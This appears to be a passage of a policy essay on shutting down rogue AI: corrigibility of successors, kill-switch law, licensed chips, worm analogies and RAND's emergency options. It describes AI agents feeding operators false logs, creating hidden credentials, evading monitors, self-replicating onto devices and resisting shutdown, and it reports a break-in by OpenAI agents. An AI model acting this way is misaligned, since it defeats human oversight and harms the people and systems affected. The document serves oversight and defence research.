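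Thorstad thinks the proposal sacrifices too much performance. In his example, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two moves, or five if it presses a button. The longer game could offer far more coins, but the neutral agent chooses between the two lengths at random. He compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. Thornley had already replied to a similar comparison, arguing that this reasoning goes wrong only for someone who cares which outcome occurs, and that his agent has no preference between a short run and a long one.

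That answers the charge that the agent is confused, but the agent still loses the coins. How much this matters depends on how often useful work requires an agent to extend its own run, which we can't learn from a small game. Thornley notes that if the only agents people can switch off aren't useful, developers may build useful agents that people can't switch off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining the uncertainty of the off-switch game with the kind of preference gaps Thornley proposes, and with utilities in which some considerations outweigh any amount of others.

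### Would successors inherit corrigibility?

Self-improvement replaces one AI with another, so a corrigible first version helps little if later versions resist shutdown. Soares and colleagues meant their definition of corrigibility to cover an AI that modifies itself or creates new agents. *Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of the shutdown problem, likewise counts an AI as shut down only if any agents working under it have shut down too. These definitions clarify the requirement but don't explain how to meet it.

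Shutdownability is easiest to preserve in exact copies. Thornley points out that a copy has the same parameters as the original, so a shutdownable agent that copied itself would produce shutdownable copies. This would help against a process that spread without improving itself, at least until someone retrained a copy.

A newly trained successor would not necessarily inherit an agent's neutrality about shutdown. Thornley accepts that an agent might create others that resist shutdown, but argues that this would be difficult. The agent would have to change the new agent's parameters to remove its neutrality without losing its abilities. That would probably require training, and the agent would then face Salib's problem of getting its successor to share its goals. Thornley also expects that watching for the creation of such successors would be easier than watching for every possible form of resistance.

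Like Salib's argument, this is much less reassuring when a company has assigned the AI to train its successor, because corrigibility could then disappear through an ordinary mistake. The AI's own alignment problem doesn't protect people from that, since an AI that can fail to pass on its goals can also fail to pass on its willingness to be switched off. An AI that is neutral about its own shutdown also has no particular reason to try to make its successor neutral, just as Armstrong's indifferent robot has no reason to repair its button.

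Small failures would accumulate over many generations. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing corrigibility on to the next, the chance that it survives ten generations is about 60%. At 99% per generation, the chance is about 90%. Tests between generations could improve these odds, but they would have to catch an AI that cooperated only because it was being tested. A faster loop would also leave less time for testing.

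There is little evidence on whether a new model would inherit neutrality from the model that trained it. Thornley discusses the question in a paper he last revised in July 2026, but he offers an argument, not an experiment. Cullen and colleagues tested whether neutrality carries over to new situations, but not to new models. Until someone tests this, it is safer to repeat the shutdown training and the tests for every generation, with people rather than the previous model deciding what goes into them.

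## Who could cut off the computers, the network or the power?

If an AI won't accept being switched off, people have to stop it from outside. That should be easiest when the AI runs on machines they can find, in a country whose authorities want to act. But in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied how the US government would cut an AI's electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so at the necessary speed.

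### Six steps from monitoring to a power cut

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the least precise and most costly at the end.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the AI | The developer or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnect it from networks and revoke its access | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
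| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Force others to disconnect the facility from the network | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the building's operator | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
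| Disconnect the facility from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

These steps are much better protection against an AI that has malfunctioned than against one that is working to stay on. If each of the first five steps failed one time in five, and the failures were unrelated, all five would fail together only once in 3,125 emergencies. But a capable AI could cause several failures at once by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, taking over the systems that would carry out the order, or sending its operators false records so that they never saw a problem. Colgan and colleagues argue that a hostile AI would try to cause exactly this combination of failures.

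### What the companies can stop themselves

Companies can monitor their models, revoke their access and shut them down without asking a court. OpenAI rewrote its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

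Under this rule, a severe alert should now lead to a pause unless staff can rule out a real problem. Staff who received the alert of 27 June had let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. With the 30 minutes for checking, a pause could take about an hour. That would have been soon enough to interrupt the July agents, which took hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, but it might be too long for an agent that could copy itself in minutes.

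OpenAI is also building tools to halt every test of a given type at once, and to end tests automatically if staff don't answer a page. Its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The company told two members of Congress about this work in September but did not give them the logs of the July incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

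Automatic shutdown saves the time needed to wake somebody, but it only works if the monitor detects the problem. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at catching this type of behaviour, and a different type might still go undetected.

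Monitors can miss many attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks and ran them past its monitoring ten times. The monitoring caught 8 of them every time and missed half of them in all ten runs. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

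Other companies sell kill switches to businesses that use AI agents. Salesforce's "Agent Kill Switch" can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But an operator can only block credentials it knows about, and none of these products or procedures stops a copy on somebody else's machines.

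### An agent on leased machines

Colgan and colleagues illustrate this gap with a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a leading model for private use and retrains it for commercial cyber operations. It runs the agent on rented machines in a colocation data centre, a building that houses computers for many customers. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the model's developer no control over the agent or the machines.

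Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It begins extracting payments that look like consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders trying to stop it. The firm notices nothing because the agent feeds it false logs.

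The developer can't shut this agent down, and revoking its known credentials would leave its other credentials working. The firm could turn off the machines it rents, but it would first have to believe outsiders over its own records. The data centre's operator could turn them off instead, if it were willing to cut off a customer whose account looked normal. If everyone declined, the authorities would have to go to court.

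Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose an agent for this story that is only moderately dangerous. Officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation, but they are more likely to hesitate over an agent that has stolen money and might do something much worse.

The case also shows why it matters who is responsible for an AI. The white paper defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight, following *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Elika Somani and colleagues. Colgan and colleagues distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary breakdowns, in which the authorities can order an owner to act. In the leased-machine case, the agent has an owner, but the owner cannot control it and may not know that anything is wrong.

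### Why the power might stay on

American electricity law has no procedure for cutting off a runaway AI's power. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the people who wrote the rules did not plan for a facility that had to be disconnected at once, or for a computer system that could endanger people thousands of miles away. The authorities might eventually get a court order, but the AI could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. Colgan and colleagues therefore think that going to court is the realistic option if private companies won't act, and they call disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best.

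Besides the legal obstacles, somebody has to find the right building. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so an agent could be in any of many smaller, less visible sites. Even an agent's developer can struggle to find every copy, as OpenAI discovered in July.

A more basic problem is that data centres have backup power so that a grid failure doesn't interrupt their customers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A utility could therefore obey a disconnection order immediately and still not stop the AI. Somebody would also have to shut off the backup supply, which probably means getting the operator to cooperate or sending people into the building.

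Cutting the network would contain an AI even if backup power kept the machines running, because without a connection it couldn't reach its victims or send its weights anywhere. But a large data centre has many connections, which belong to different companies, and the authorities would have to contact every company. Each one would also want to know whether an urgent demand to disconnect a customer was lawful, and at present nobody could answer with confidence.

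All of this assumes that the agent stays where it is. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that a shutdown probably won't work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere before people can detect it and issue an order, and that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. How worrying this is depends on whether the model's weights move too. The program that directs an agent may be small enough for an ordinary computer, but if it relies on a model on a company's servers, the company can still cut it off. An agent that takes the weights with it needs somewhere with enough chips to run them, which for now probably gives the authorities some time with the largest models.

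### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

A government can remove a model from service within hours if the company cooperates. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

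Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the department probably relied on export controls, which let it require a licence by sending a company a letter, without public consultation. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The legal argument is uncertain because people who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog suggests the rules are a "strained fit". Only ten days earlier, the White House had issued an executive order setting up a voluntary review of new models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) points out that the order expressly created no licensing requirement.

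The two sides disagreed about whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow technique, which exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It said this evidence did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but it supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models through a clear and fair process set out in law.

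About two weeks later, the government let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. It was not clear what had changed officials' minds, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That makes it hard to learn from the episode how strong the evidence for such an order should be, or what a company should do to have it lifted.

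The order shows that the state can act quickly, but it was otherwise an easy case. Anthropic controlled access to the models and chose to obey, and the models did nothing to prevent their withdrawal. Removing a model from sale also does not necessarily stop it from running inside the company, where the self-improvement loop would be. A badly drafted order could even make the problem harder to fix. Rozenshtein warns that export controls on the weights might shut out some of the foreign researchers whom a company needs for that work.

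### Emergency powers in law

The main US proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut off their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the Secretary could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct by an AI killed at least 10 people or did $100 million in damage. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

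The bill would clarify who can give the order, but it would not solve the leased-machine case. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* says the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million worth of compute. The mid-sized firm would probably fall below that threshold. The original developer might be above it, but would have no switch connected to the firm's rented machines. This supports Colgan and colleagues' general complaint that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out the decision.

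The bill was still in committee in early September. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two more bills that members of Congress introduced that month. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards agency develop guidelines for controlling AI agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act is another kill-switch proposal.

The European Union already has a power of this kind under Article 93 of its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Officials can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which is sensible when a safety test is disputed but slow when an agent is spreading. Another limit is that the power concerns models on the European market. The Next Web notes that the model mainly responsible for the July break-in was an internal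 one that OpenAI never put on sale, so it is unclear whether even the Act's duty to report serious incidents applied.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers turn off a data centre or AI system that posed a catastrophic risk, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. They would get as much notice of a shutdown as possible and could challenge it in the High Court. After an incident, they would have to fix the problem and add monitoring before restarting.

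This proposal fits the leased-machine case much better, because ministers could give the order directly to the building's operator, who would already have the equipment and some practice with it. The right to challenge an order protects operators from mistaken orders, but a challenge could also delay the shutdown until it was no longer useful. A legislature could avoid that delay by letting the shutdown take effect at once and having the court review it afterwards.

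Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly said that a kill switch would do little to protect Britain from superintelligences built in the US, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

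They are right that a British switch can't stop an American model. But the government's reason doesn't apply to a rogue agent in a British data centre, which is one of the cases the amendment's supporters had in mind. Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group Control AI backed the amendment, said the switch would help if somebody used British data centres for cyberattacks. A switch that works only in Britain could still be useful. The better objection is that the government might use the switch by mistake.

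### Chips that need permission to run

Many of these obstacles would disappear if the chips could shut themselves off. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation, which it compared to an operating licence. An agent running on such chips would stop when the chips lost their authorisation, even if they still had grid or backup power.

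The design works best if licences expire by default. Suppose each chip needs a new licence every 24 hours. The issuer could then stop an agent by refusing to renew the licences of the chips the agent runs on, which would stop working within a day. Nobody would have to send a shutdown command through a network that the agent may control. The authorities might not need to find the building where the chips are, but they would have to know which chips to refuse.

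A shorter licence stops an agent sooner but makes every legitimate user more dependent on the issuer. With one-hour licences, a two-hour failure at the issuer would shut down every chip in the system, including those that hospitals rely on. The issuer would also be an obvious target, because an AI that stole the means of issuing licences could keep its own chips running and turn off those used by people trying to stop it.

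Versions of this technology already exist, but the think tank says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate so that every new chip had the mechanism, and chips already in use would remain a gap in coverage for years.

Governments may also distrust a switch that another country controls. In a survey by the technology company Proton, cited by ITPro, 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, already complains that Britain's reliance on foreign technology companies gives them and their governments a kill switch over its infrastructure. Licensed chips would make that complaint much more persuasive unless the countries buying them had some say over the licences.

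### False alarms and delay

The harm from stopping an AI by mistake depends on how much people rely on it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the US, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. Companies also lose time and money when they stop their AI work. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July incident, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

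Waiting for better evidence reduces the risk of acting on a false alarm but gives a rogue AI more time to escape. Suppose that an AI that escapes does 1,000 units of harm, and that investigators need six hours to find out whether an alarm is real. A slow agent with a 5% chance of copying itself elsewhere each hour has about a 26% chance of escaping before they finish. A fast agent with a 50% chance each hour will almost certainly escape. The table compares the average harm from stopping the AI at once with the average harm from waiting, both when stopping it means pausing one test (1 unit of harm) and when it means cutting off a shared data centre (200 units).

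| Response | Chance that the alarm is genuine | Act at once | Wait six hours, slow agent | Wait six hours, fast agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one test | 1% | 1 | 2.7 | 9.8 |
| Cut off a data centre | 1% | 200 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| Cut off a data centre | 40% | 200 | 165 | 395 |

With these numbers, staff should pause a test even if 99 alarms in 100 are false, which is a good argument for OpenAI's 30-minute rule. But a 1% chance that an alarm is real does not justify cutting off a data centre. If the chance is 40%, the right decision depends on the agent's speed, which investigators may not know.

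The calculation leaves out three risks. Staff who have shut down several systems because of false alarms may become reluctant to do it again, and an attacker could set off an alarm to cause an outage. A real AI might also do a good deal of harm during the six hours without moving anywhere.

Preparation can change the decision as much as better evidence can. If the hospitals and utilities that use the building had tested backups elsewhere, cutting it off might do 50 units of harm rather than 200. At a 40% chance that the alarm was genuine, waiting would then do about 121 units of harm on average, even with the slow agent, so the authorities should act at once. The backups only help if the authorities have the legal power to cut off the building and somebody has already worked out how to shut off its backup power.

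## What could be done once copies had spread around the world?

If an AI had already copied itself abroad, shutting down one building would not stop it. People would have to find copies in many countries, often on machines whose owners didn't know about them, and delete the copies faster than new ones appeared.

### Why removing almost every copy may not be enough

Suppose a million copies are running, and a worldwide operation removes 99.9% of them in a day. That leaves 1,000. If those double every day, there are 1,024,000 copies ten days later.

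A sustained effort to remove copies would work better than a single large one. If the copies double daily, their number falls as long as defenders remove more than half of them every day. At 60% a day, the number shrinks by a fifth daily, and a million copies fall to one in about two months. Slower spread makes removal much easier, as the table shows.

| Doubling time | Time for 1,000 copies to become a million | Share defenders must remove each day to stop growth |
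|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 days | 50% |
| 3 days | 30 days | 21% |
| 7 days | 70 days | 9% |

The copies can't keep doubling forever, because they run out of machines to infect. If defenders also fix the security flaw on each machine they clean, the last 1,000 copies have few machines left to spread to. This only works while the AI depends on known flaws, and an AI that could find new ones would keep gaining access to more machines.

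The arithmetic also assumes that every copy is equally easy to remove. Defenders would find the easy ones first, and the last ones left would be on machines that nobody maintains. Stored copies that aren't running would not be counted.

### What limits a self-spreading AI

METR described an early version of this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), in which AI agents copy themselves across the world's computers and coordinate with one another. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues broke self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting up a copy on new hardware and staying there for a long time. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks and found no credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of the parts and were improving rapidly. The British government's AI Security Institute warned that the risks might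 be "especially difficult to reverse".

Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* describes laboratory tests in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to find weaknesses in a network of computers and copy themselves to another machine. By 2026 some models could do both. Success rates in such tests had risen sharply within a year, and Anthropic's Claude Opus models exceeded 80% in some scenarios, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test networks to "soft jelly" and thought the results might be far less scary in a company with even moderate monitoring.

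Outside a laboratory, the first obstacle is hardware. Some of the best models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. If each takes one byte, the file is 5 terabytes, and sending it over a 100-megabit connection takes more than four and a half days. The copy then needs a data centre to run in, so sceptics quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) doubt that AI models could move around efficiently or find enough computing power to survive on their own.

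Smaller models need less hardware. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which reports experiments they did at Anthropic with models that anyone can download. They split a 26-billion-parameter model from Google across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box had enough memory for the model, but together the boxes ran it slowly. At the same ratio, one copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model would need about 2,900 boxes and would almost certainly be too slow to be useful.

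The researchers also released an AI worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, into a simulated network of eight machines. It had to find the other machines, copy itself over and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four out of five trials. The smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

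The experiments made it easy for the worm to spread. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines did not ask for a password. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Their objections to the headline are fair, but many cheap devices are badly protected, and the results show that a model no longer needs a data centre to run. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that the chance of AI spreading by itself was "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

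Money is another limit, because an AI has to pay for any computers it rents. It often has to prove its identity too. Hetzscholdt (2026) argued in a September blog post, *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*, that identity checks and the difficulty of staying installed held models back more than a lack of ability. He also warned that new payment systems for AI agents could let them buy their own computing power. An AI that steals its hardware avoids both payment and identity checks.

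Stealing computing power makes detection more likely, however. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus from the University of Toronto and other institutions that runs its AI model on the graphics chips of the computers it infects. People who own expensive graphics chips may well notice that something else is using them. If a cheap TV box were infected, its owner might just think it had become slow, but a TV box can't run much of a model. For now, the machines that could run a dangerous AI are mostly ones that somebody watches, though the people watching can miss things for weeks, as happened with OpenAI's agents in 2026.

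In October 2026, Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that a full escape was still hypothetical, despite that year's break-ins. If a small model did fully escape, Zhou and Freeman would expect the number of copies to double every few days, which would put that escape in the lower rows of the table.

### Two worms and a leaked model

People have already tried to get rid of software that nobody could call back. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the early internet, apparently without meaning to do damage. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, so that administrators couldn't keep it out by faking an infection. Copies accumulated until the machines stopped working. The usual estimate is about 6,000 infected computers, a tenth of the internet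 at the time.

Morris soon wanted to stop the worm, and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for him, but the worm had disrupted the network so badly that the instructions arrived too late to help. Some institutions had disconnected to protect themselves, which cut them off from the people working on a fix. Programmers at Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere still managed to analyze the worm, and within a few days it was largely gone. It existed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting a machine removed it, and fixing the flaws it used kept it from coming back.

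Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers from November 2008, lasted far longer. Microsoft had published a fix the month before, but millions of people hadn't installed it. Estimates in January 2009 ranged from 9 million to 15 million infected computers. Microsoft's security products were still finding the worm on about 1.7 million machines in 2011. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reported that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the outbreak, although the attackers had abandoned the worm, and found that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. Other counts gave about 400,000 infections in 2015 and about 500,000 in 2019.

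These counts come from different methods, so they can't be compared exactly. But a fall from 9 million to 1 million in six years means the number halved roughly every two years. At that rate, getting from a million to the last copy would take nearly forty more years, and judging by the 2019 figure, it would probably take longer.

Containment worked much better. Every day, infected machines tried a list of web addresses where the worm's creators might have left instructions. A group of companies and researchers worked out the lists in advance and registered or blocked the addresses. When a new version raised the number of possible addresses from 250 a day to 50,000, the group got help from the organisations that manage web addresses in more than a hundred countries. Millions of computers stayed infected, but the worm's creators largely lost the use of them.

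Published weights are even harder to remove, because the people who hold them usually want to keep them. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link that let anyone download the weights. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but a website can delete only its own copy, and the model continued to circulate. Nobody knows how many copies exist. When a company publishes a model deliberately, it has no legal grounds to ask for most copies back.

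LLaMA's release did not cause a catastrophe, and within a couple of years few people had reason to run it, because better models were available for free. The weights will probably exist for as long as people keep computers. Whether that matters depends on what the model can do and how well defences have improved since its release. A model that could help design a biological weapon might still be dangerous decades later, because people can't fix a flaw in the human body the way Microsoft fixed Windows.

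### Where the comparison with worms breaks down

An AI would be easier to stop than Conficker in some ways. Conficker was a small file that did very little most of the time, while an AI model takes up gigabytes and uses a lot of computing power whenever it works. If each copy ran across 15 TV boxes and needed all of them, switching off a random 10% of the boxes would interrupt about 79% of the copies. The remaining boxes could regroup, but they would have to find one another first.

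In other ways an AI would be much worse. Conficker could do only what people had programmed it to do, and when defenders blocked its addresses, people had to write a new version, whereas an AI could write its own. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried, so it could work out unfamiliar devices in a way that older worms couldn't. An AI might also notice the clean-up and change its behaviour. Nobody was steering Conficker during most of its clean-up, so we can infer little from its slow decline about how long an AI could survive if it was trying to.

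The Morris worm and Conficker also left the rest of society working, so engineers could telephone one another, buy new equipment and wait for a fix. An AI that controlled communications or power supplies could take away these options.

### RAND's three options for the worst case

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines that much more dangerous AI. In the paper's scenario, the AI is spreading around the world or has already spread, is about to cause a catastrophe, and can keep going without people to maintain it. Vermeer looks for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice, with effects across the world. He considers electromagnetic pulses, shutting down the internet, and using AI tools to attack the rogue AI.

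The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth. Each explosion would produce a pulse that sends a voltage surge through wires and circuits on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse could put 500 volts through a one-centimetre antenna, which may be enough to destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal walls would reduce the pulse's field tenfold, and masonry and concrete also help. Data centres, the most obvious targets, may be among the better-protected buildings. The power grid is more vulnerable because its cables are very long. Nobody could find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

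The number of weapons is another problem. A single explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere takes time to recover after each one. The rest of the world's land would escape the strongest effects. Fewer weapons would be enough if the authorities knew exactly which data centres to hit, but then they could probably cut the power there instead.

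Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them and retaliate. Vermeer adds that the pulses would have to hurt the AI more than they hurt people's ability to fight it. If the AI had shielded robots or good backups, the attack might destroy the computers and power supplies that people needed most. His conclusion that this may not be a viable option seems right.

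An internet shutdown would do less physical damage and would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. There are three places to attempt it: the system that routes data, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and the physical cables and buildings.

The routing system has no central switch, so to shut it down the US government would need to control nearly all of the largest network companies at the same moment, and many of them are foreign. The directory looks easier to shut down, because 12 organisations run its 13 root servers, the master copies on which the rest of the directory depends. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if the root servers were shut down, it would take about a day for most lookups to fail, because other computers store copies of the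 directory's answers. An AI could also bypass the directory by using numerical addresses directly.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be even harder, since it has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private networks would still carry some of the rest, and an AI that could tolerate delays might need very little traffic.

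These methods would at best contain the AI. Somebody would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks, emergency services and factories would lose connections they rely on. The institutions that disconnected in 1988 had the same problem on a tiny scale.

Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI's copies and delete them, and is the only one of the two tools that could eradicate it. The vermin would behave much like a rogue AI themselves. He suggests giving them a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

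A hunter/killer AI has to be strong enough to beat the rogue AI and still obey people, and these requirements may conflict. The hunter may be too slow if people have to approve each step, but letting it act freely may leave them with two AIs they can't control. Vermeer isn't sure that both requirements can be met. He calls AI tools highly speculative but still thinks they are more likely to work than the other two options.

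He also suggests combining the options by using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and nuclear pulses as a last resort. But a shutdown would also stop the AI tools from spreading, so they could remove the rogue AI only from computers they had already reached or ones where people installed them by hand.

### What follows from RAND's paper

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, since hurried action by one country is dangerous and probably insufficient. Vermeer also concludes that preventing such a crisis is essential if no good remedy exists.

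He uses "prevention" to mean anything that stops the crisis from occurring, including halting development, researching how to make AI safe, and using some AI systems to guard others. His paper supports taking great care before release, but he doesn't compare these approaches, so it gives no basis for choosing between forbidding superintelligence and developing it under strict controls.

His test is also very demanding. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and anything that takes long negotiations. He also does not consider deterring the AI or bargaining with it. He calls the analysis preliminary and says that other options deserve study. The paper makes a good case that the United States could not improvise an effective response to the worst kind of AI. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that still needs people to maintain its chips, or about what many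 countries could do together with a rehearsed plan.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND ran a role-playing exercise called Robot Insurgency to find out how officials might behave in such a crisis. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of the exercise, held over two months from the spring of 2025. Each run lasted about two hours and had a different group of players. The 50 players, 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts, played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president, and had to recommend what to do.

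In the first half, a huge cyberattack has hit cars, drones, robots, water systems and power supplies, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate or reveal their goals.

The players' decisions depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to deter China elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its cooperation in the same week, so blaming the wrong party on the first day could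 undermine the response a week later.

An AI could gain time to spread just by making its attack look like the work of a foreign government. Even without any deception, investigators who had seen many attacks by states and criminals, but none by an independent AI, might reasonably suspect a state first.

Some steps made sense whoever was responsible. The players wanted to strengthen the defences of essential services, isolate data centres that might be compromised and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They wanted to shut down particular systems, but didn't know which were most at risk or whether the government could do so. In the second half, their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in two of the runs disagreed about whether the public should help by smashing suspect machines, since people might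 destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

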